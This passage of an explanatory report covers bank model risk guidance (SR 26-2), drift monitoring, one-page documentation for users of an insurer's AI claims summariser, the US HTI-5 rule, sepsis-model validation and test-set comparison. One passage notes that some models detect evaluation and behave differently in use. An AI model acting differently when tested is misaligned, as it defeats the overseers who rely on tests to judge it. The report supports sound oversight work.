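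The 25% limit applies only to excess defaults, so band D would not breach it, although its defaults were 35% below the prediction. Few people inside a bank complain when borrowers repay more often than expected, and the customers who paid too much have no way of knowing it. To catch errors in both directions, a bank also needs a threshold for defaults that fall below the prediction.

### Ongoing monitoring and drift

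Ongoing monitoring checks how changes in products, activities, clients, data and market conditions affect the model. Since defaults take a year to appear, the bank might also track the share of borrowers who are more than 30 days late after three months. If that share is 2% for branch loans and 4% for broker loans, the bank can start investigating about nine months earlier.

These changes are mostly forms of drift. Data drift, or covariate shift, is a change in the incoming cases, such as the bank's broker loans. Concept drift is a change in the right answers for similar cases. For example, if interest rates rise sharply, an applicant may be more likely to default than someone with the same income and debts was last year.

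At the insurer, data drift might mean that more claims involve several properties or disputed causes. Concept drift could follow a change in policy terms, such as a new exclusion for damage caused by contractors. New claim files would look much like the old ones, but the contractor's name would now matter. If the tool still left it out, a summary that would have been acceptable under the old terms would be wrong.

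Staff may notice the same symptoms when a vendor changes the tool, but this is neither kind of drift. A fault in the incoming data, such as a form that starts to record monthly income in the field for annual income, is not drift either. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. In this example, the bank should correct the form, because retraining the loan model on the faulty data would build the mistake into the model.

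### The population stability index

The population stability index measures data drift. An analyst divides the cases into groups, such as the risk bands or types of claim, and compares each group's share in an earlier period with its share now. The formula is:

index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm and the difference in front of it are both positive when a group's share has grown and both negative when it has shrunk, so every change in share adds a positive amount to the index. The index is zero when no share has changed.

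Suppose the insurer's claims used to be 50% simple, 30% medium and 20% complex, and are now 40% simple, 30% medium and 30% complex.

| Claims | Old share | New share | New minus old | ln(new ÷ old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

Analysts customarily treat an index below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as large change. SR 26-2 does not prescribe the index or these limits. Under these limits, an index of 0.06 would not trigger an alert for the insurer.

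But suppose the tool makes errors only on complex claims, and gets 10% of those wrong. As complex claims rose from 20% to 30% of the total, the overall error rate rose from 2% to 3%. At 4,000 summaries a week, that means 120 wrong summaries instead of 80, even though the tool treats each kind of claim exactly as it did before. The index would not reach 0.1 until complex claims made up almost a third of the total, when the error rate would be about 3.3%.

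The index can also flag a change that doesn't affect the error rate. If simple claims fell to 30% and medium ones rose to 50%, with complex claims still at 20%, the index would be 0.20. The insurer would investigate this as a moderate change, but the error rate would still be 2%. The index is calculated the same way for every group, regardless of how often the tool makes errors on it.

The usual limits also stay the same however many cases there are. In a week with 4,000 claims, a shift of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the index is only 0.06. With 50 claims a week in three groups, compared with a large earlier sample, the index would exceed 0.1 about one week in twelve even if nothing had changed. The formula also has no finite result when a new kind of claim appears, because its old share is zero. Analysts then have to merge it with another group or assign it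 a small starting share.

As in the earlier example of translated documents, an insurer that knows the error rate for each group can do better by weighting:

expected error rate = sum over all groups of (new share × error rate in that group)

This gives 3% as soon as the claims department counts the week's files. The insurer still needs audits to detect concept drift or a faulty vendor update.

The index also depends on how the claims are grouped. If the insurer grouped them by region and the mix of regions stayed the same, the index would be zero however many complex claims arrived. Handlers can help choose the groups because they are likely to know which files the tool processes poorly. They may suggest groups that do not appear in any database, such as claims with handwritten notes.

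### What model users do

SR 26-2 suggests several tasks for the people who use a model, without making any of them mandatory. Users can contribute business knowledge during development and help developers with testing. Once the model is in use, they should understand and communicate its limitations, monitor its performance, periodically review whether it is still relevant, and supplement its output with other information. SR 26-2 also notes that managers may question a model's methods or assumptions, particularly when its results are unexpected.

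A loan officer might notice that many broker applications include payslips in an identical format. This could be a sign of fraud, and the officer can report it the same day, long before any default appears in a back-test. The bank can check how reliable such suspicions are by recording them and comparing them with later results. If officers doubt 100 band C loans and 20 of those default instead of the predicted 8, the officers are probably noticing something the model misses.

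Feedback from users does not replace effective challenge. An officer who earns commission on each loan has much more reason to object when the model refuses a customer than when it wrongly approves one. Most officers also lack the authority to change a model, and may not have the statistical training to explain why it went wrong. The agencies call feedback useful but do not specify how a bank should collect it or who must respond. A deployer could therefore copy the guidance closely and still not give its staff anyone to report failures to.

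### Models from vendors

A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, training data or method, because the vendor regards them as trade secrets. The principles in SR 26-2 still apply to the model. Sound practice includes learning what the bank can about the model's design, development data and performance, and having its own staff or an outside party validate it. The bank should also document and evaluate any changes it makes to fit the model to its business.

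Vendor secrecy affects the three parts of validation unequally. It can make conceptual soundness very hard to assess, because the validators may have to rely on the vendor's description. It hinders outcomes analysis much less. The bank knows what the model predicted and which borrowers defaulted, so it can produce the whole table of risk bands without seeing any code. It can also monitor the mix of applicants. An insurer that has bought a summariser is in a similar position, since it has both the summaries and the claim files.

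A bank should check a model it buys on its own customers, even if the model did well in the vendor's tests and hundreds of other banks use it. A model that predicted defaults well for a lender in Florida may do badly in Ohio, where borrowers have different jobs and housing costs.

US agencies are also revising their wider 2023 guidance on how banks manage suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies found banks often applied the existing text uniformly, whatever the risk of the relationship. Their proposal would match the amount of checking to the risk. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), dated 13 November, announces that the public has more time to respond.

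### What changed from SR 11-7

The basic method has survived from 2011. SR 11-7 already contained effective challenge and the three parts of validation, and many banks built their procedures around it. The new guidance gives them more discretion:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks in general, with practice suited to their size | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
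| Model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | "Complex" quantitative methods, excluding simple arithmetic and rule-based software |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review of models | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
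| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Banks below the $30 billion figure may also find the guidance relevant if they use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agency had already clarified that its earlier guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year.

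SR 11-7 was also guidance, but much of it lists what banks "should" do. SR 26-2 more often describes what "sound practice involves". It also states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. But KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors will still criticise a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to violations of law.

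These changes are plausibly justified, because a small bank that spends weeks validating a minor forecast has less time for the model that approves its loans. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, contrasts SR 11-7, which focused on bad models, with the new guidance, which recognizes that not using models is also risky. But discretion also makes it easier for a bank to neglect a model with no known faults, when an annual review might find some. The agencies have published no comparison showing which effect is larger.

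### Generative AI after SR 26-2

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI from the guidance. They explain in a footnote to SR 26-2 that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores card payments for fraud but not a language model that a bank uses to estimate the same risk, even if both produce a number.

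The excluded tools are still governed, since the same footnote refers banks to their existing risk management for anything the guidance does not cover. But banks have to work out the details themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this, especially for agents.

In April, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request asks the public for evidence before the agencies decide whether to act. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned on 9 July, and there is no sign that the agencies had issued it by late November. A separate request from the FDIC alone, covered in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination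 program as AI threats grow*, concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that tells its examiners what to consider when evaluating how banks use AI in ordinary business. The title uses the federal government's new name for AI in general and does not refer to machines more intelligent than people. The law firm Steptoe notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the framework imposes no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

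The OCC's framework bases scrutiny on what a tool can do and how much harm it could cause. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the OCC's example that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The simple agent would not count as a model under SR 26-2 if it had no statistical or financial theory behind it.

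The framework covers human reviewers in more detail than the April guidance does. According to Greenberg Traurig, a reviewer may need expertise, information, time and the authority to reject or halt an action, and a large volume of approvals can undermine the review. The framework also covers supervision of the tool over many cases. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An insurer that tracked only its 2% error rate would be monitoring average performance but not rare events, such as a wrong summary that leads it to refuse a very large claim.

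### Rules in the UK, Canada and Singapore

CRA says international approaches to model and AI risk are diverging. They differ, for example, on whether a tool that produces text counts as a model.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations for model risk management in statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so a tool that summarises loan applications could fall within it.

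Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks. It defines a model by how it processes data to generate results, and explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. If the invented insurer were Canadian, it would therefore probably have to treat its claims summariser as a model.

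In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions in general. The guidelines would cover generative AI and AI agents directly, so an institution would not have to decide whether a summariser is a "model" before applying them. Institutions would be expected to identify where they use AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls in proportion.

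The same summariser could be outside the main US guidance, arguably within the UK's, expressly covered in Canada and subject to separate AI guidelines in Singapore. These differences have little bearing on whether it needs checking, because a US bank that used it to decide loans could lose as much from a missing fact as a Canadian bank could.

### Whether the principles carry over to language tools

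Supporters of the bank approach argue that most of its principles apply whether a tool produces numbers or text. In either case, a deployer can list its tools, judge which ones matter, and give independent people the power to stop them. Before SR 26-2 appeared, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a US trade group, argued that existing principles should apply to banks' adoption of AI and that regulators should clarify how. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, likewise argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

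Supervisors seem to have acted on this view. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, cites unnamed sources who said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess how banks handle AI. In October, regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

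The objection to applying bank validation to language models concerns its methods more than its aims. A default model gives one number for a defined purpose, and the bank can later compare that number with whether the borrower defaulted. A language model can produce many acceptable summaries of the same file, and nobody can fully list them in advance. Its provider may also change the model between validations. Steptoe reports that, under the OCC's framework, validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when a tool's outputs vary or when updates, new prompts or third parties change its behaviour.

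How well each part of the practice carries over can be seen by comparing the invented bank and insurer:

| Practice | Loan-default model | Claims summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examine the inputs, assumptions and training data | Examine the instructions, the documents supplied and the intended use; most of the language model's training data is unavailable |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predictions with defaults a year later | Compare summaries with auditors' reading of the files, in the same week |
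| Comparison with a rival | Use a simpler statistical model | Use handlers' own summaries, or a second language model that may share the same errors |
| Ongoing monitoring | Track defaults by band and the mix of applicants | Track audited errors by type of claim, the mix of claims and changes by the vendor |
| Effective challenge | Independent experts who can get the model changed | The same |

The review of conceptual soundness carries over least well from the bank to the insurer. The insurer can find out that its tool cannot read scanned pages, or that the tool's instructions never mention exclusions. But it has no equivalent of the bank's list of inputs and their estimated effects, so it has to rely more on testing outputs.

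Outcomes analysis can work for summaries even though there may be no single correct one, because auditors can usually agree on whether a summary left out a decisive fact. They do not have to wait a year for results, and they can check the files behind refused claims, whereas the bank cannot back-test loans it refused. The auditors' judgement is less certain than a record of defaults, so the insurer should measure how often two auditors disagree.

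The OCC's framework adapts the old principles to these conditions. Morrison Foerster reports that some of them "may be instructive", but that a bank may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of its work to how quickly a tool changes, how much its outputs vary and how far the bank relies on third parties. Those features justify more frequent testing, but not weaker independence. If a vendor updates its model every month, the insurer has reason to repeat its audit just as often, but no reason to let the vendor, or the manager who chose it, decide whether the tool has passed.

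## What documentation must tell the people who use the tool

Validators may learn a lot about a tool's weaknesses, but this helps a claims handler only if someone passes it on. A handler can spot a wrong date of loss in a summary without documentation, because the right date is in the file. But a handler can recognise other failures only by knowing what the tool is supposed to do. If a summary mentions no phone calls, for example, the claimant may not have phoned, the tool may have missed a call, or the vendor may never have designed it to read call notes.

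### What staff can't recognise without each item

Staff need to know what a tool is intended for to judge any of its output. If the vendor built the summariser only to condense evidence about the damage, a handler who knows this can see from the first day that summaries may leave out exclusions. A handler who doesn't know this may assume that no exclusion applies when the summary mentions none.

Documentation must list excluded uses because the tool will usually answer anyway. If a claims handler asks whether a claimant is lying, the answer will be as fluent as the tool's summaries, and the handler won't be able to tell from it that nobody has measured how often such answers are right.

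An expected error rate is much more useful when it is broken down by type of case. A handler who knows that the tool does badly on files with translated documents can read all ten that arrive in a week. This takes 100 minutes and could expose about two wrong summaries, half of the wrong summaries that handler receives in a week. Reading ten files chosen at random from the week's 200 would expose about one wrong summary every five weeks. The expected rate also gives auditors a baseline for later comparisons.

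A list of known errors helps handlers interpret what is missing from a summary. If they know that the tool can't read scanned images, they will open a scanned phone note themselves instead of assuming that the summary covers it. The insurer should keep adding errors that its audits find to the list.

Staff also need to know which data the tool uses and how old they are. If the insurer introduces a new exclusion in September, a handler who knows that the tool still uses the June policy wordings can foresee that its summaries may omit facts relevant to that exclusion. For a predictive tool, staff need to know what data it was trained on too. A loan officer who knows that a default model was trained only on branch loans has reason to doubt its estimates for customers who come through brokers.

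A handler who notices that summaries have become shorter since Tuesday can check the change log and find that the vendor replaced the language model on Monday. Without a log, each of the 20 handlers may assume the difference is due to chance. The date of the change also narrows down which summaries need rechecking. If the insurer discovers a fault two weeks after the change, it has about 8,000 summaries to consider instead of every summary since launch. However, a log with no new entry doesn't rule out a change, because providers sometimes change models without announcing it.

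Finally, staff need a contact for reports, because someone who hears from all 20 handlers can see patterns that no single handler would.

### A sheet for the claims summariser

All of this can fit on one page. The insurer's sheet might look like this:

| Claims summariser | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Use it to | Find the facts you need to decide a property claim |
| Do not use it to | Judge whether a claimant is honest, set a settlement, or summarise injury claims. Nobody has tested it for these. |
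| How often it is wrong | About 20 summaries in 100 if the file contains translated documents, and about 1 in 100 otherwise (audit of 390 files, October 2026) |
| Known errors | It cannot read scanned images, including some phone notes. It sometimes invents a cause of damage. It sometimes leaves out exclusions. |
| What it works from | The claim file, and the policy wordings in force on 1 October 2026 |
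| Latest change | 5 October 2026: the vendor replaced the language model |
| Report problems to | The claims quality lead. Send the claim number and the summary, even if you have already corrected the mistake. |
| This sheet expires | At the next change of version, or on 31 January 2027 |

Validators need much more information. They should know that the audit results are consistent with true error rates of 13% to 29% for files with translated documents and 0.2% to 3% for the others. They should also know how the auditors chose the files and who settled disputes, and they need a record of how the insurer set up the tool. Under SR 26-2, banks are likewise expected to document the changes they make to a vendor's model.

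A handler with twelve minutes per claim doesn't need any of that to decide which files to open. Most handlers probably won't read the validators' document if the insurer gives it to everyone, and the validators can't check the figures if they get only the one-page sheet.

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Most current AI documentation derives from two proposals. One, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021), borrows an idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their operating limits. It lists questions for anyone who assembles a data set, such as why they made it, how they collected the data, which uses it suits and who maintains it.

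*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document to accompany each trained model. Each card covers the model's intended and out-of-scope uses, the data, and the model's performance on different groups of people. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists separate error rates for older and younger men and women. The cards are meant for readers ranging from software developers to people the model affects.

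*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a one-page label for a tool that predicts sepsis, designed specifically for the staff who operate it. The label includes directions for use and a warning against relying on the model in intensive care, where nobody had evaluated it. It is similar to the insurer's sheet, but the article doesn't test whether the label helps clinicians catch errors.

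Developers of large language models now publish system cards, some more than a hundred pages long, that mainly report tests of a model's abilities and safety. These can help a vendor or validator choose between models, but they are much less useful to a claims handler. The insurer's tool combines a model with the vendor's instructions and software that selects documents, and the model's developer can't know how often this combination misses a policy exclusion. The instructions for use that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems are closer to what staff need.

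### How complete the documents are, and whether they help

Published documentation often lacks the information that would help staff most. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually filled in the section on training, but often left out limitations and evaluation.

Large developers have also become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers changed some indicators and added companies, so the same firms may not have become that much more secretive. The index is also only indirect evidence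 about documents for staff, since a company could score highly without helping a claims handler notice a bad summary.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the right information helps people catch errors. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how well an AI system performed on particular kinds of case. Their 225 participants judged product reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate, partly by helping them identify the system's failures. This supports listing error rates by type of case. Qazi and colleagues found that accuracy ratings also helped physicians, but they showed a rating for each recommendation, which a general document can't provide.

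In both experiments, people saw a little relevant information during a short task. No study appears to have tested whether a model card, a system card or a sheet like the insurer's changes how many errors staff catch in their daily work. The case for the sheet is therefore based mostly on reasoning about what people need to know.

### The US rule on decision-support tools

US health regulators made this kind of documentation compulsory for a time. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) revised its criteria for certifying electronic health record software in a rule known as HTI-1. Certification matters commercially because healthcare providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*).

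HTI-1 covered decision-support tools, such as sepsis alerts, that developers supplied as part of certified software. Developers had to provide "source attributes", facts about where a tool came from and how it works. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the developer, the funding source, revision dates, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of training and test data. Users had to be able to read the attributes in plain language, on the screen or through a link. A healthcare blog, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), counts 31 attributes for predictive tools, including known risks, validation results and plans for monitoring. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

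The requirement applied from the start of 2025. On 29 December of that year, ONC proposed in the Federal Register (2025) to abolish it. Software developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed an attribute, or that the rule had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test an algorithm on local data. It had estimated that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, but now concluded that the benefits were not appearing. It also objected that HTI-1 bound certified developers but not other technology companies selling similar tools.

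ONC's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. The attributes had been available for less than a year, and the agency cited no survey or usage data, so the lack of public evidence may only mean that nobody had collected any. The claim about clinicians came from companies that bore the cost of the rule, but it is still plausible, because few doctors would read 31 items about an alert while treating a patient.

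The proposal as a whole drew over 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision-support requirements unchanged. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters argued the main readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety. If so, the number of clinicians who opened the attributes would be a poor measure of their value.

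ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. It removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34, but it went ahead with its plan to cut AI documentation requirements. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, argues that developers will have more time to support providers' specific needs.

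Developers may continue to supply the information, and hospitals can demand it in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require it at purchase and again with every model update. A large hospital may be able to insist on this, but a small clinic has less bargaining power. Hospitals and clinicians objected to the final rule's approach because it leaves healthcare providers to vet AI tools themselves, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that rule would restore any of the requirements.

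### Documents that go unread or out of date

Staff are more likely to use information that appears when they need it. The insurer could add a line above the summary of any file with translated documents, saying "About one in five summaries of files like this has a serious error." Each handler would see it on about ten of 200 summaries a week, rarely enough that they might keep noticing it. A single line beside the output might work even if clinicians ignored the attributes required by HTI-1, because HTI-1 let developers put those behind a link.

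A notice like this could also do harm. Half of the insurer's errors are in files without translated documents, and handlers may check those files less carefully if they see no warning. The insurer should measure how many errors handlers catch in both kinds of file before and after it adds the notice.

Deployers can often take the figures for such notices from their own records. Nonalgorithmic reports that an AI tool in a Medicare pilot in Texas approved 62% of requests to cover treatment, and that human review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the tool had not. Some reviewers may have had information that the tool lacked, so a reversal does not always mean that the tool made an error. But a reviewer who knew the reversal rate would have good reason to examine each unapproved request closely.

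Documents go out of date because updating them is usually a separate task from updating the tool. To prevent this, HTI-1 required developers to review the information regularly. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists this duty among those that HTI-5 removes. An annual review would still be too slow for a vendor that updates its model every month.

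The insurer could instead refuse to release a new version to handlers until someone has updated the sheet. If the tool's screen and the sheet both show the version number, any handler can see when the numbers don't match. The expiry date gives some protection against changes that the vendor doesn't announce.

Updating the error rates takes longer because it requires a new audit. Until the insurer has done one, it should label the old figures "measured on version 4.2" so that handlers know nobody has yet checked whether the new version makes the same errors.

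## Building a test set and rerunning it

An audit of live cases can measure a new version of a tool only after handlers have started using it. To find out earlier whether the new version is worse than the old one, the insurer can run both on a test set, a fixed collection of cases with agreed right answers. Both versions summarise the same claims, so a difference in their results can't come from a change in the incoming files.

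### Why a vendor's test results are not enough

Any deployer should test a vendor's tool on its own cases, just as a bank should test a default model it buys. The hospital tool mentioned earlier, which had an area under the curve of 0.63, shows how much this can matter. It is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to US hospitals.

That figure comes from a 2021 study by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan. NHLBI, the US institute that supported the research, describes the design in its summary, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. The researchers examined ten months of records from 2018 and 2019, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations, and compared the model's alerts with which patients had sepsis. The rounded figures below are estimates based on the 18%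 of hospitalisations that had an alert.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | about 6,100 | about 29,800 | 35,903 |

The model issued alerts for 18% of hospitalisations and detected 33% of the sepsis cases. Random alerts at the same rate would have detected 18%. Only about 12% of the model's alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

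Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and attributes the gap to what each test counted as a right answer. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

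The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. Results in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have predicted its own result from Epic's figure or Michigan's.

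Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on local data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the original at every site. Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86 was reasonably accurate this time.

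Local testing was still necessary because the sites needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site would have needed to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the wrong threshold could miss many patients or send its staff far too many alerts. Even with the right threshold for each site, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis.

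Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients. They cite Epic's figures that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the original.

### Choosing the cases and agreeing on the answers

The insurer starts with real claims, perhaps 200 drawn at random from those it closed in the past three months. If it chose only claims that had caused complaints, the set would mostly contain errors that people already notice. It should keep the original scans and emails, not just the extracted text, so that the test covers every step the tool performs.

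The 200 random claims would include only about ten files with translated documents, and perhaps no very large claims. The insurer therefore adds 100 cases that are rare or would be costly to get wrong. These might be 40 files with translated documents, 20 with scanned phone notes, 20 with unusual exclusions and 20 very large claims. It labels these cases as additions so it can leave them out when it estimates the ordinary error rate.

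Two experienced handlers then read each file and list the facts that a summary must include. They work separately and, as in a blind audit, don't see the tool's summary. A third person settles any disagreement and writes down the reason. The record for the burst-pipe claim described earlier might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Why it is in the set | Added for its unusual exclusion |
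| The summary must include | Home empty for 47 days; total repair cost of £3,150 |
| The summary must not include | Any cause for the burst, since the plumber gave none |
| Disagreement | One handler also required the separate costs of the floor and the cupboards |
| Decision and reason | Not required, because the split does not affect what the insurer pays |

Without the recorded reason, the next person to score a summary might fail it for omitting the separate costs. The tool would then appear to have got worse when only the scoring had changed. If the handlers still disagree after discussion, the insurer should accept either answer or leave the case out of the score.

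If two people each read all 300 files at ten minutes per file, they need 100 hours in total. Each later run takes ten hours if someone can compare a summary with the list of required facts in two minutes.

The vendor should not see the answers, because it could then improve the tool on those 300 claims without improving it on others. The files are harder to keep secret if the tool runs on the vendor's computers, but the insurer can forbid the vendor by contract to train on them, and can send them in the same format as ordinary claims. Rao and colleagues mention another reason for using the same format. Researchers have found models that can detect when someone is evaluating them, and such models may behave differently in use. If the vendor needs examples of errors to work on, the insurer can supply a separate batch.

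### When to rerun it

The insurer should run the test set before handlers first use the tool, and again after any change to the model, the prompt or the data source. The prompt is the written instructions that the vendor's software gives the model. If the vendor adds even one sentence asking for shorter summaries, the tool may start to leave out exclusions.

A change of data source may require changes to the test. Suppose the insurer buys a new document scanner. The scans in the test set came from the old machine, so a rerun would give the same results even if the tool couldn't read the new scans. Someone would have to rescan the paper originals on the new machine.

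The insurer should also rerun the set at regular intervals to catch unannounced changes. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question. Once a month seems reasonable for this insurer, since ten hours of scoring is little work for an office of 20. A rerun can't detect drift in the incoming claims, so the insurer still needs blind audits of live cases.

### What a perfect result proves

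Suppose the tool summarises 300 randomly chosen claims without error. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a tool with that error rate would get all 300 right about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If nobody has seen an error in *n* cases, the upper limit of the error rate, with 95% confidence, is:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

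The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet experienced a particular disaster, for samples of more than 30 patients.

An error rate of 1% would mean 40 wrong summaries a week at the insurer. To be confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the insurer would need to test 3,000 cases and find no errors. The limit is also much looser for small groups of cases. If the tool made no errors on 40 randomly chosen files with translated documents, its error rate on such files could still be as high as 7.5%.

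### Comparing two versions case by case

The vendor now offers the insurer a new version. The insurer runs both versions on its 300 test cases, and someone scores the summaries without knowing which version produced them.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 252 | 18 | 270 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 258 | 42 | 300 |

Accuracy fell from 90% to 86%. Both figures are well below the tool's usual 98% because a third of the test cases were chosen for their difficulty or cost.

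Both versions received the same cases, but a test for two unrelated samples allows for one version having received harder cases than the other. On these results, that test would give a p-value of about 0.13, meaning that if the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, avoids this problem by using only the cases whose result changed. Here, 18 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

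(18 − 6)² ÷ (18 + 6) = 144 ÷ 24 = 6.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.014, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The formula is an approximation and is less reliable with fewer than about 25 changed cases. Calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly gives 0.023, which leads to the same conclusion.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to detect language models that have become less accurate after a change meant to make them cheaper or faster. The adapted test looks only for declines, which makes it more sensitive. By the paper's formula, if 8% of cases change, as here, 300 cases give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of four points. The same chance of detecting a two-point fall takes about 1,240 cases. An insurer that finds no significant difference in 300 cases therefore can't conclude that the new version is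 just as good.

They also recommend removing cases that are unlikely to change, because these add cost without helping the comparison. They nearly halved one large benchmark this way while keeping most of the cases that changed. The insurer should be more cautious about removing cases, because it also uses the set to estimate an error rate and because a faulty update could break summaries that every earlier version got right.

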